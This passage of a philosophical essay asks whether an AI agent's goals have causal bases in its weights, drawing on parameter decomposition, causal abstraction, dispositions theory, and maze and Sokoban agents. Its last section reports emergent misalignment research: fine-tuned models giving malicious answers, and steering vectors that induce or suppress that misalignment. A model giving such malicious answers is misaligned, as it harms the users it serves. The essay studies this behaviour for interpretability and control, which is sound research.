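Gao and colleagues got small circuits by forcing most of a network's weights to zero. Ordinary training doesn't do this, so an ordinary grid agent might steer through slight contributions from many weights. On the third view, those contributions together are the causal basis of the steering.

### The case for the view

The definition in *Three theses about dispositions* does not require the properties in a basis to be few or close together, or anyone to be able to name each one. The bonds that make a glass fragile run all through it, and nobody concludes from this that its fragility has no basis.

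A basis can also be specific to one behaviour without being local. Suppose a layer takes in two numbers and multiplies them by the matrix

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

Grid prompts produce the input (1, 1), and requests for rhymes produce (1, −1). The outputs are (4, 4) and (2, −2). All four weights contribute to both outputs, so no group of weights belongs to the grid prompts alone. But the matrix is also a sum:

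$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

On a grid prompt, the first matrix in the sum produces (4, 4) and the second produces (0, 0). On a request for a rhyme, the first produces (0, 0) and the second produces (2, −2). Subtracting the first matrix from the weights would therefore remove the response to grids and leave the rhymes unchanged. The first matrix is part of every weight's value, and it is a good candidate for the basis of the response to grids.

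However, there are endless ways to write a matrix as a sum. The same $W$ is also

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and here both parts contribute to both responses. In fact any matrix can appear in such a sum, because a second matrix can always make up the difference. So it means very little to say that a network "contains" a pattern unless there is a rule for choosing the sum.

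### Parameter decomposition

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) proposed such a rule. It treats all of a network's weights as one long vector $\theta$ and looks for components $P_1, P_2, \dots$ that add up to it. Each component has as many entries as $\theta$, so it can span several layers. In the paper's example, a network's knowledge that the sky is blue might involve neurons in many layers and still correspond to a single vector. Removing that vector should change the output only on inputs where the network uses the fact.

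The components have to meet three requirements. They must add up to the original weights, which Braun and colleagues call faithfulness (a circuit's faithfulness is different, because it concerns only the output). As few of them as possible should be necessary on any one input. And each should be simple, meaning that it involves few layers and has a low rank, or number of independent directions, within each layer. Both matrices in the first sum above have rank one, because their rows are multiples of each other. Leaving out some refinements, the search minimizes

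$$\mathrm{MSE}\Big(\theta, \sum_c P_c\Big) + \beta_1\, D\big(f_\theta(x), f_{\kappa(x)}(x)\big) + \beta_2 \sum_{c\ \text{active}} \sum_l \mathrm{rank}(P_{c,l})$$

The first term is the mean squared error between the weights and the sum of the components. In the second term, $\kappa(x)$ is the sum of the $k$ components with the most influence on the output for input $x$, and $D$ measures how far the output using only those components is from the full network's output. The third term sums the ranks of the active components in every layer $l$, though in practice Braun and colleagues use a smoother quantity than rank. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how much each term counts. Without the third term, a single component equal to the full set of weights would be a perfect solution.

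They tested the method on toy networks where they thought they knew the right answer. One network compresses five input features into two numbers and then reconstructs them, and each column of its weight matrix matters only when the corresponding feature is present. The method recovered the directions of the five columns almost exactly, but their magnitudes were about 11 per cent too small. Standard matrix factorization methods could have found at most two components here.

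Another toy network has 50 neurons but computes 100 functions, so some neurons have to contribute to more than one function. Braun and colleagues found a component for each function, and removing half of the components hardly changed the output as long as they kept the one for the active input. Some components partly computed a second function. When the researchers divided the neurons between two layers, the components spanned both layers, although more of them mixed two functions. Someone who searched neuron by neuron or layer by layer could easily miss a basis like this.

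The method is too computationally demanding for real language models. Each component has as many parameters as the network, so a thousand components of GPT-2 small would need 124 billion parameters. The results are also sensitive to settings, especially $k$, which researchers must choose in advance. Because the method measures simplicity layer by layer, it may count a computation as more complicated only because it is spread over more layers, which is a problem for researchers looking for distributed patterns.

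### Random ablation

In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the memory required by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. Each piece of a 768-by-768 matrix takes 1,536 numbers to store instead of 589,824. A pattern that spans several layers then consists of several pieces, which researchers have to group afterwards.

They also stopped choosing $k$. A small trained function estimates the causal importance $g_c(x)$ of each piece $c$ on each input $x$, from 0 to 1. During training they multiply each piece by a random number

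$$m_c \sim \mathcal{U}(g_c(x), 1)$$

drawn evenly from the range between $g_c(x)$ and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays intact, while a piece with importance 0 may shrink by any amount or vanish. The training lowers the importances as far as it can while keeping the output the same for all these random numbers.

This is a stricter test than switching off everything outside a circuit at once. If two pieces cancel each other, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one alone changes the output, so both count as important under the stricter test. The test can also distinguish path *a* from its idle backup in the small backup network, which removing whole paths could not do. Suppose someone labels path *b* important and path *a* removable. If they remove only path *a*'s output weight, unit $a$ still suppresses unit $b$, and $G$ falls to 0. If the labels are swapped, $G$ never falls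 below 1, however much of path *b* they remove.

On the toy networks, Bushnaq and colleagues recovered the expected components with almost no shrinkage. They also added a middle layer that only copies two numbers, to test whether the method would split it needlessly. The method used two of its 20 available pieces, the fewest that can add up to that layer.

In the network with 100 functions, though, the two methods disagreed. The earlier one split the matrix that reads out the neurons into about 100 components, roughly one for each function, while the later one found a single component of rank 50 that the network used on every input. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of $k$, which is plausible, but their own method also splits this matrix into about 100 components if the penalty on importance is too high. The outputs then match the original less well, which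 is a reason to prefer the single component, but the number of components found can still depend on a setting.

### A decomposed language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a successor of this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights. The main change is that they search for the most damaging combinations of ablations as well as testing random ones. They left out the model's vocabulary table, which holds more than half of the weights, and split the rest into about 10,000 pieces in use. The model needed an average of 205 of these, or 2.1 per cent, at each token.

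In the attention layers, the pieces typically spanned several heads. This favours the distributed view over the circuit view, at least for circuits made of whole heads, because it shows that a computation can be specific without belonging to any single head. The researchers could also edit some of the pieces by hand to make intended changes to how the model predicts emotions.

It is less clear whether the chosen pieces are sufficient. The original model had a loss (a measure of error in predicting text) of 2.71, and all the pieces together had a loss of 2.72. Using only the pieces that had some importance on each input gave a loss of 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12 per cent of its training. So a good deal of what the model does is missing from those pieces.

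The important pieces are also sensitive to what happens to the other pieces. A search for damaging ablations of the supposedly unimportant pieces made the output diverge from the original by 0.83 on a standard measure after 20 steps, and by 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that complete robustness is desirable, and the intact model never undergoes such ablations. But if the important pieces work only while the others stay in balance, that balance is either part of the basis or a background condition, as the MLPs were for the circuit of 26 heads.

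### Causal abstraction

Parameter decomposition identifies weights but not what they compute. To claim that a distributed pattern tracks the location of the goal cell, researchers need an account of when a network carries out a particular algorithm. Geiger and colleagues defend one based on causal abstraction.

They illustrate it with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A pair of squares and a pair of circles count as alike, and so do two mismatched pairs. One algorithm checks whether the objects in the first pair match and stores the result as $B_1$, does the same for the second pair to get $B_2$, then checks whether $B_1$ equals $B_2$.

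A network implements this algorithm if there is a translation between them under which interventions match:

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the algorithm, $i$ is an intervention on the network, and $\omega(i)$ is the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. "Run" gives the resulting values, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. The condition requires more than right answers on ordinary inputs. For example, if a researcher patches in the activations that stand for "$B_2$ is different", the network must answer as the algorithm would if someone set $B_2$ to "different".

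Researchers who studied a network trained on this task could not match $B_1$ and $B_2$ to separate groups of neurons. They found a match after rotating the activations, that is, describing them along new axes that each combine many neurons. This supports the distributed view, because the researchers could control the network through variables that no group of neurons held. But it also raises the question of which translations to allow.

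### The triviality problem

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if a translation can be any reversible function of a layer's activations, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves the task, given some mild conditions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must preserve all the information about the input and have, for each possible output, some activation that would produce it. The network must also be large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into it in order.

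Roughly, this works because the translation can compute the algorithm's answer itself. The layer contains all the information about the input, so a complicated enough function can calculate that answer and map it to an activation that makes the network output it. The network need not ever produce that activation on its own.

The experiments went further than the proof, because some of the networks could not do the task. Sutter and colleagues had language models complete a sentence with "Mary" or "John" and compared them with an algorithm whose only variable is the order in which the names occur. A flexible translation made the output of untrained models with random weights match the algorithm's predictions perfectly. It also worked, though less well, on two small trained models that had never learned the task. When they allowed only linear translations, the match improved roughly as the model's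 own performance did, and became nearly perfect only towards the end of training.

The distributed view faces a serious problem. If a pattern is present whenever some translation reveals it, then an untrained grid agent already has a pattern for reaching the goal cell and another for avoiding it.

The requirement that a basis be sufficient rules out the untrained agent, because an agent with random weights does not steer. The match must come largely from the translation. But the requirement doesn't answer the proof so easily, because the proof is about networks that do solve the task. Such a network has a basis for solving it, and rival algorithms that give the same answers would all seem to describe that basis correctly.

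### Restricting the translations

One remedy is to allow only linear translations, such as rotations. The triviality result then no longer applies, but the restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and some don't. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences, that used a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and the vector's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. They know of no similar case in a pretrained large language model, so the restriction is reasonable there for now, though new evidence could show that the assumption is wrong.

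Their own answer relies on generalization. They accept that, if every translation is allowed, a network implements every algorithm that meets the conditions. But they deny that every such fact is explanatory, because a good explanation of a competence should predict what happens in new cases. If a child compares pairs of faces using $B_1$ and $B_2$, she should also be able to compare pairs of arrows, provided she can tell up from down. They cite work by Huang and colleagues in which linear translations helped predict whether a model would cope with altered versions of a task.

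An experiment by Sutter and colleagues supports this answer. When they fitted a flexible translation to sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, the match largely disappeared. Their translations still worked on new examples that resembled those they were fitted to, so the test has to use inputs of a new kind.

Generalization matters because it shows whether a translation has captured something about the network or has only memorized examples. But it is an indirect test for a causal basis, which must also operate. In one of Geiger and colleagues' examples, this second condition settles the question faster. Their circuit computes the final answer from all four objects in a single step, and it also has a unit that compares the first pair but has no effect on the answer. Under a suitable translation the circuit still implements the algorithm with $B_1$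 and $B_2$, although "setting" $B_1$ requires rewriting the functions of two units. Geiger and colleagues attribute the feeling that this isn't the circuit's real algorithm to our ideas about good explanation. A simpler objection is that the unit is idle and so cannot be part of the basis for the answer.

### Patterns and artefacts

The triviality result applies less directly to parameter decomposition, because the components consist of the network's own weights and must add up to them. However, a trained function chooses which components to keep on each input, so in principle its choices could supply the answer. It might keep a component that always favours "left" on some grids and one that always favours "right" on others. The requirement that the output stay the same when any of the discarded components are restored is meant to prevent this, since the two components would then conflict.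 The language model met this requirement only in part, so the risk there is reduced but not eliminated.

The components in the toy networks are good examples of distributed bases. They exist before any input arrives, they are sufficient for the behaviour on the inputs that use them, and removing them stops it. The component of rank 50 probably qualifies too, but its 50 pieces do not qualify separately. Many other sets of 50 pieces would have the same sum, so these particular pieces are artefacts of the description. The pieces of the language model are better regarded as candidates, since they reproduce its behaviour only approximately.

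If researchers find a direction with a linear translation, and it still controls the output on new kinds of input, it is also more than an artefact. But it is a direction in activation space, so the basis would be the weights that write to it and read from it. A translation gives no reason to believe in a basis if it fits an untrained network equally well or fails when the names change.

For the grid agent, the best evidence of a distributed basis would be a set of components that the steering depends on in both empty and walled grids. Removing that set should stop the steering without affecting unrelated abilities, and removing any combination of the other components should leave the steering intact. If the steering depended on different components in different grids, each set would be the basis of a narrower disposition.

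## The view that a goal is many dispositions with many bases

On the fourth view, the steering normally has different bases in different kinds of grid. "The goal of reaching the cell" is then a convenient label for a collection of narrower dispositions, much as "athletic" can cover both fast running and accurate throwing. Whether a goal is such a collection depends partly on how networks work and partly on an older dispute about dispositions that manifest in several ways.

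### Ryle's polite guest

In an example from Gilbert Ryle (1949), a polite dinner guest passes the salt when his neighbour asks for it, and also when he notices the neighbour looking around the table. A polite guest also thanks the host and doesn't interrupt. No single pair of stimulus and response sums up politeness, so it is a multi-track disposition.

Ryle thought that calling the guest polite lets people infer what he will do, but does not report an inner state that makes him do it. Part of his argument, which Kistler discusses in *The Material Mind*, is that the cause of an action must be an event shortly before it, whereas politeness lasts for years. On this view, the guest passed the salt at that moment because he heard his neighbour ask for it. By the same reasoning, saying that the agent has the goal of reaching the cell lets people predict its moves, but it would be a mistake to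 search the network for the goal.

Kistler replies, following John Stuart Mill, that lasting conditions contribute to effects as much as changes do. The current in a copper wire depends on the voltage and the wire's resistance even while both stay constant. A network's weights also stay constant while the prompt changes, yet altering the weights alters the agent's moves. The reply works, so Ryle's argument gives no reason to stop looking for causes inside the network. But Kistler's reply doesn't refute a weaker version of Ryle's view, that a sentence about a goal can support accurate predictions even if no single inner state causes all the predicted behavior.

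### One disposition or a family

*Multi-track dispositions* (Vetter 2013) gives a test for whether a disposition has only one track. Some conditional of the form "if the thing underwent S, it would do M" must be true of everything that has the disposition, leaving finks and masks aside, and every manifestation of the disposition must be a case of doing M after undergoing S.

Fragility fails this test. If S is a hammer blow, a glass that shatters when dropped has not manifested its fragility. If S is any kind of stress, the conditional is false of many fragile things, since a vase that would break under a hammer may survive a temperature change.

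Even the disposition to break if struck has more than one track, because blows vary in strength. In Vetter's example, a vase called Ming breaks under any blow of at least 5 newtons, and a more delicate vase called Meissen breaks under any blow of at least 1 newton. If the stimulus is a blow of at least 5 newtons, Meissen's breaking under a blow of 2 newtons doesn't count as a manifestation. If the stimulus is a blow of at least 1 newton, the conditional is false of Ming, which can survive such a blow. The only exceptions are very exact dispositions, such as the disposition to break if struck with a force of exactly 8.35 newtons. Vetter concludes that ordinary dispositions have infinitely many tracks.

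One response, which Vetter attributes to Brian Ellis, is that "fragile" is an umbrella term for many exact dispositions and that fragility itself is not a property. Alexander Bird accepts that fragility is a property but holds that the exact dispositions are more fundamental. Vetter rejects both positions, partly because in physics the general disposition seems more fundamental than the exact ones. Coulomb's law gives the force between any two charges at any distance. If a particle's dispositions to repel another at each exact distance were more fundamental than its charge, it would be unclear why they all fit the same formula.

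She proposes defining a disposition by its manifestation alone. For example, a fragile thing is one that can break easily, whatever the trigger. By this standard, the grid agent has a single disposition to reach the goal cell, however many kinds of route it takes.

Bird (2020), in *Possibility and the analysis of dispositions*, objects that different dispositions can have the same manifestation, in which case only their stimuli distinguish them. For example, one agent might go to the marked cell when told to, and another when told to stay away. *Vetter on Multi-Track Dispositions* (2025) raises the related objection that Vetter does not say when two apparently unrelated dispositions are tracks of the same one. This gap is serious if the aim is to understand a network, because an agent might reach the cell in one grid by tracking its location and in another by always keeping a wall on its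 left. Counting both as one disposition would hide that difference.

### Kistler's argument from inseparability

Kistler offers a way to fill the gap. His main example is electric charge. An object with charge $q$ has at least four dispositions, which physicists describe with four formulas:

$$F = qE, \qquad F = k\frac{qq^*}{r^2}, \qquad F = q\,v \times B, \qquad \mu = \tfrac{1}{2}\,q\,r \times v$$

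A charged object undergoes a force in an electric field, and also when it moves through a magnetic field. It exerts a force on other charges at a distance. When it moves in a circle, it has a magnetic moment, like a small magnet.

These are different dispositions, with different stimuli and manifestations, but nothing has one of them without having them all. Kistler thinks that an object's dispositions generally have different causal bases, but that when they are inseparable, it is reasonable to assume they share one, in this case the charge. He calls such a property a power, or in *Powerful properties and the causal basis of dispositions* a "powerful property". If charge were only the conjunction of the four dispositions, as Bird's view implies, nothing would explain why they always go together. Someone who knew about three of them also couldn't discover that charge involves a fourth, because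 the conjunction of three would be a different property.

Kistler adds that the case for a single property is stronger for mental dispositions, such as shyness or the ability to speak French, because they have many more manifestations. This seems doubtful. More varied manifestations do make a unifying explanation more valuable, but his argument starts from inseparability, and people often have one part of a mental disposition without the others. For example, many people can read French but can't follow it on the radio.

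### Four routes to one cell

Suppose that an agent reaches the marked cell in each of these situations:

| Situation | What the agent does |
| --- | --- |
| Open grid | Walks straight to the cell |
| Wall in the way | Moves away from the cell at first, to get round the wall |
| Locked door | Fetches a key |
| Another player in the way | Asks the player to move |

One possibility is that a shared component, $g$, represents the marked cell as the place to reach, and that the parts of the network that handle walking, detours, keys and requests all use this information. If $m_i$ is the part that handles situation $i$, the agent reaches the cell in that situation only if it has both $g$ and $m_i$. Researchers have found directions in activation space for some goal-like traits, and a component like $g$ might produce such a direction.

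Alternatively, the network might have four separate mechanisms, $h_1$ to $h_4$, none of which represents the outcome. One might make the agent pick up any key near a locked door and go through the door, while another makes it follow walls. All four lead to the marked cell because training happened to align them.

Kistler's argument would seem to favour the shared component if the four dispositions always occurred together. But networks, unlike charged particles, are trained, and training that rewards an agent for reaching the cell in all four situations can produce four separate mechanisms. Their common origin in training would then explain why the dispositions occur together. Similarly, a penknife has both a blade and a corkscrew because the manufacturer included both, and nobody infers that they work by the same mechanism. The important question is therefore whether some of the dispositions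 can occur without the others after training.

The causal basis thesis holds in both cases. If the mechanisms are separate, each of the four narrow dispositions has its own basis. The broad disposition to reach the cell in all four situations also has a basis, $h_1$ to $h_4$ together, because the 1982 definition allows a basis to be a complex of several properties. This complex is minimal, since removing any one mechanism would leave the agent stuck in one of the situations. But only one of the four mechanisms operates in any given run.

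The causal basis thesis is consistent with a goal having either one basis or many, so evidence for separate mechanisms is not evidence against it.

### New situations and removal

The two possibilities imply different behavior in a fifth situation, such as a river with a boat on the bank. An agent with the shared component already represents the cell as the place to reach, so it should use the boat if it knows how. An agent with four separate mechanisms has nothing that connects boats to the cell, so it might stay on the bank even though it can row when asked.

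This test requires checking the agent's abilities, because an agent that cannot row will fail in either case. Success is also hard to interpret, because the river might resemble a wall closely enough to trigger the mechanism for walls, which would then take the agent along the bank to a bridge. Testing the agent in several unfamiliar situations that call for quite different actions would provide better evidence than testing it in only one.

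They also differ on what it takes to remove the goal. If the goal depends on $g$ alone, removing $g$ would stop the agent from heading for the cell in all four situations. If it depends on four separate mechanisms, a developer would have to find and disable all of them. Suppose that an attempt to disable any one component succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance of removing the goal is then 0.9 with $g$ alone, but $0.9^4$, or about 0.66, with four mechanisms. A developer who tested only open grids could also conclude that the goal was gone when three of the mechanisms were still intact.

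Removing $m_3$ and removing $h_3$ both stop the agent from getting past locked doors, so losing the behaviour in just one situation does not distinguish the two possibilities. Researchers would have to look for a component whose removal affects all four situations. Even finding one would not be enough, since the component might only process the description of the grid, and removing it would stop the agent from going anywhere.

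Activation patching could provide stronger evidence. Researchers could record the suspected shared component's activation on an open grid with a different cell marked, then insert that activation while the agent faces a locked door. If the agent fetches the key and goes to the cell marked on the open grid, and similar patches also redirect it in the cases with the wall and the other player, the four routes probably depend on a common representation of the destination.

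### Evidence from arithmetic and other tasks

Correct behaviour across many cases can look more unified than the mechanism behind it. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that language models solve arithmetic problems with a "bag of heuristics", meaning many narrow rules rather than one general procedure. It classifies one neuron in layer 30 under two heuristics, one for results that fit the digit pattern 005 and the other for results between 4 and 6. Among number tokens, this neuron favours "5", "005" and "05" most strongly.

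The model doesn't add as a pocket calculator does, though someone who saw only its correct answers might reasonably have guessed that it did. The arithmetic result is therefore a warning against inferring a component like $g$ from reliable steering. But it doesn't quite match the picture of four separate mechanisms either, because a neuron that favours results between 4 and 6 cannot pick out the right answer alone. Several heuristics presumably have to combine on each problem, so the bases for different problems could overlap. The labels also leave part of the neuron's behaviour unexplained, because the next seven numbers it favours include 948 and 891, which fit neither heuristic.

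Rai and colleagues compared circuits across variants of the same task, and their results also suggest overlap. In most pairs, only one of the two circuits worked on the other's prompts. If the variants shared one mechanism, both circuits should have worked, and if their mechanisms were entirely separate, neither should have. This is only indirect evidence about goals, but a grid agent could show the same pattern if its circuit for walled grids contained everything it needed on open ones, plus something for detours.

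A search on mixed prompts can also hide separate mechanisms, as it did with addition and the box task. Finding one circuit using prompts from all four grid situations would therefore not show that the agent had a shared component. Researchers would need to study each situation separately and then compare the results.

Behavioural evidence indicates that some apparent goals are made up of dispositions that can occur separately. When an experimenter offers language models pairs of options, they consistently report preferring some outcomes to others, such as more lives saved. Some researchers have inferred from this that models have human-like values. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* tested whether models also produce better work when doing so would help bring about the outcomes they say they prefer, and found that they did not. The quality of their work did change in response to encouragement to try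 harder, instructions to play a role, and signs that a task was harmful.

Those other effects show that the models could vary the quality of their work, so inability is unlikely to explain the lack of extra effort. In people, stating a preference and working towards it are usually two tracks of one desire, but these models did the first without the second, so Kistler's argument gives no reason to posit a common basis for them. The experiments did not test the models' internals, though, and a shared component could still influence the stated choices without affecting effort.

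*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* argues that researchers need to study how a model behaves in different contexts to understand it, just as neuroscientists need to study behaviour to understand the brain. The case of the four routes fits this argument, since a component that predicts the agent's moves on open grids may look like the goal until someone tests the agent on a grid with a locked door.

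### Goals as patterns in behaviour

Interpretationists can accept that the agent has four separate mechanisms and still say that it has one goal. On their view, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended, a thing has particular beliefs and desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent who has them. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this view to the agent in Smallville that planned a party. Without the goal of holding the party, little would unify its many conversations that day or explain why the party took shape. An interpretationist could say the same about an agent whose goal was not written in a text file, if it behaved the same way.

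Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, likewise note that interpretationism does not require mental states to have particular internal correlates, because patterns in a system's overall behaviour can be enough. The pattern is real on this view. Someone who knows that the agent is trying to reach the cell can predict that it will fetch the key without knowing anything about its weights.

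Dennett requires that describing a system as having a goal explain it better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. This is his answer to the common worry that interpretationism attributes goals too easily, since one could describe a thermometer as wanting to report the temperature. The thermometer fails the test because its mechanism explains everything it does just as well. The agent with four mechanisms might pass while nobody understands them. If researchers worked them out, a list of four rules might predict the agent's moves more accurately than the goal does, particularly at the river.

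Other theories of desire require more than dispositions to act. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) examines both internal representations and dispositions to act, and argues that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation. If desiring an outcome requires an internal representation of it, an agent with $g$ could qualify, but an agent with only $h_1$ to $h_4$ would not, because none of those mechanisms represents the outcome.

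Interpretationism and the causal basis thesis are compatible because the first is about which goals an agent has and the second is about what causes its behaviour. An interpretationist can truthfully say that the agent has one goal while a researcher truthfully says that four mechanisms produce the behaviour. If the agent stays on the riverbank, the interpretationist may have to attribute a narrower goal, such as reaching the cell by land. Removing that goal would still require finding all four mechanisms.

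## How far goal-like behaviour has been traced to parts of a network

Most circuits found so far perform narrow tasks, such as choosing the right name or closing a string. In a few studies, researchers have looked for the parts of a network that make it head for a place, follow a plan or misbehave across many unrelated conversations. They have found components that partly control this behaviour, but not a small set of weights that is sufficient to produce it.

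### A network that looks for cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines a network with 3.5 million weights that moves through mazes. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained it with a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which they always placed near the top-right corner during training. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes heads for the corner.

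Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner separate. Using three distances, they predicted whether the network would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after they controlled for the length of the path to it. So the network seems to have at least two goal-dispositions, and the layout of the maze affects which one manifests.

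Each layer of this network contains channels, which are grids of activations that correspond roughly to positions in the maze. About halfway through the network there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, or 32,768 activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and picked out 11 whose high values follow the cheese. They replaced the values in those 11 with values from another maze. The network's most probable move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

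Researchers set a single activation in one channel of a maze-solving network to +5.5 and left the weights unchanged. The network often went to the corresponding location in the maze and ignored the real cheese, though the edit could not send it to every location. They scored edits by the typical probability of each step on the path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, editing one channel scored 0.647 and editing all 11 channels studied scored 0.695. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so something outside those 11 channels, which the study did not identify, also guides the network to cheese.

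### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player must push every box onto a target in a walled grid. The player cannot pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network that had learned the game from rewards, with no built-in model of how the game works. Their probes read the activations for each square and predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto it or push a box off it. Together, the predictions traced routes across the board. When the agent had to stand still for the first five steps of a level, the routes became more accurate as it waited.

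Bush and colleagues also edited the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the direction they wanted at the start of the long route. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases when the edit concerned its own path, and in 56 to 81 per cent when it concerned a box's path. Random vectors of similar size succeeded about 30 per cent of the time in five of the six comparisons, and 4 per cent in the sixth. The plans clearly influence the agent's moves, but some of the effect might come simply from disturbing the network.

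Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that single channels show the plan in another network of the same design, so probes were unnecessary. A high value at a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will move right from there, or push a box right. They counted 59 such path channels out of 96. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 per cent. The greater number of path channels doesn't fully explain this difference, since erasing the stored values in a random 37 of them still cut the share by 41.3 per cent.

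Taufeeque and colleagues also examined the weights that build the plan. A kernel is a small block of weights that the network applies at every square. Some kernels start a path beside a box or a target, and others extend a path by one square or turn it. Obstacles produce negative values, which the same kernels carry back along the path, erasing its last few steps so that another route can replace it. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but it solved a 40-by-40 level when the researchers multiplied the extension kernels by 1.4. This is good evidence that these weights work as described. The account is still partial because the researchers could not interpret 21 of the channels.

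### Activation directions and standing weights

The maze network is disposed to go to cheese even when nobody is running it, but its cheese-tracking channel has a high value only while the network is processing a maze with cheese in it. So the activation, like the unit values in the small network, can't be the basis of the disposition. The basis must be in the weights that set the channel's values according to the cheese's location and the weights through which those values later affect the network's output.

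Sokoban complicates this a little, because the network carries some activations over from one move to the next, so a plan can last for many moves. But each plan is for one level. Before that level begins, the agent is already disposed to solve it and the kernels are already in place, but the agent has no plan for it yet.

The same point applies to a direction in activation space, which is a pattern of activation across many units. A direction is special in a particular network only because some of the network's weights write to it and others respond to it. It can be said to exist even when the network is idle, in the sense that the activations could point that way, but so can every other direction, including random ones.

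For this reason the kernels in Sokoban are the closest thing in these studies to a standing basis for goal-like behaviour. The goal itself might be in the kernels that start paths at the targets, since these link the plan to targets in particular, while the extension kernels would help an agent reach any destination. If researchers altered the path-starting kernels to respond to some other object, and the agent then pushed boxes onto that object, this would be strong evidence that these kernels are the part of the basis that determines which outcome the agent pursues.

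### Emergent misalignment and persona vectors

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, usually on a small set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate depends heavily on the questions. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight selected questions but 6 per cent on a set of 48.

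Tests for emergent misalignment grade a model's answers and don't check whether it changes its actions to bring about an outcome, so they measure something more like a character trait than a goal. Emergent misalignment is still relevant here because it is broad. If one component were responsible for malicious answers about money, medicine and politics, a disposition to pursue a goal might also depend on a small part of the network.

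Several groups have found directions that seem to control the trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) call theirs persona vectors. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a description of a trait in ordinary language. It collects activations from responses with and without the trait, and takes the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{with}} - \bar{h}_{\text{without}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

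The second equation describes steering, in which researchers add the vector, multiplied by $\alpha$, to the activations $h$ while the model runs. A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Researchers can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activations point in the vector's direction.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. The researchers used a separate network to divide the activations of one middle layer into 2.1 million features, each with its own direction. From the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning, they chose the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest, named "toxic persona", is active on speech by morally dubious characters. Steering the original GPT-4o towards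 this feature made its answers misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

The ten features have different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas a sarcasm feature did lead to factual errors. No single feature's effects exactly matched the misbehaviour of any fine-tuned model. Wang and colleagues say that they have a limited understanding of how the features relate to behaviour, and that improving it may require work on circuits.

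Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) computed a direction from the average difference between a model's activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to an aligned model made it misaligned, and removing it from many different misaligned models made them more aligned. The shared direction is good evidence that these models have something in common, but not that the same weights produce the direction in each model.

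### What adding a direction can show

Adding a direction can make a model misbehave even if that direction isn't what normally makes misaligned models misbehave. In the small backup network, unit $b$ is 0 whenever $x = 1$, because path *a* produces the behaviour on its own. If an experimenter sets $x$ to 0 and forces unit $b$ to 1, $G$ reaches the threshold and the behaviour occurs, although unit $b$ never produces it in the intact network.

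Something similar may have happened in the maze network. Mini and colleagues made a "top-right vector" by comparing the activations for a maze with those for an altered version whose reachable corner was higher up. Adding the vector made the network more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it did not make this less likely. They also made a "cheese vector" from the difference between the activations for a maze with cheese and those for the same maze without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Only the cheese results suggest that what the vector captures normally contributes to the behaviour.

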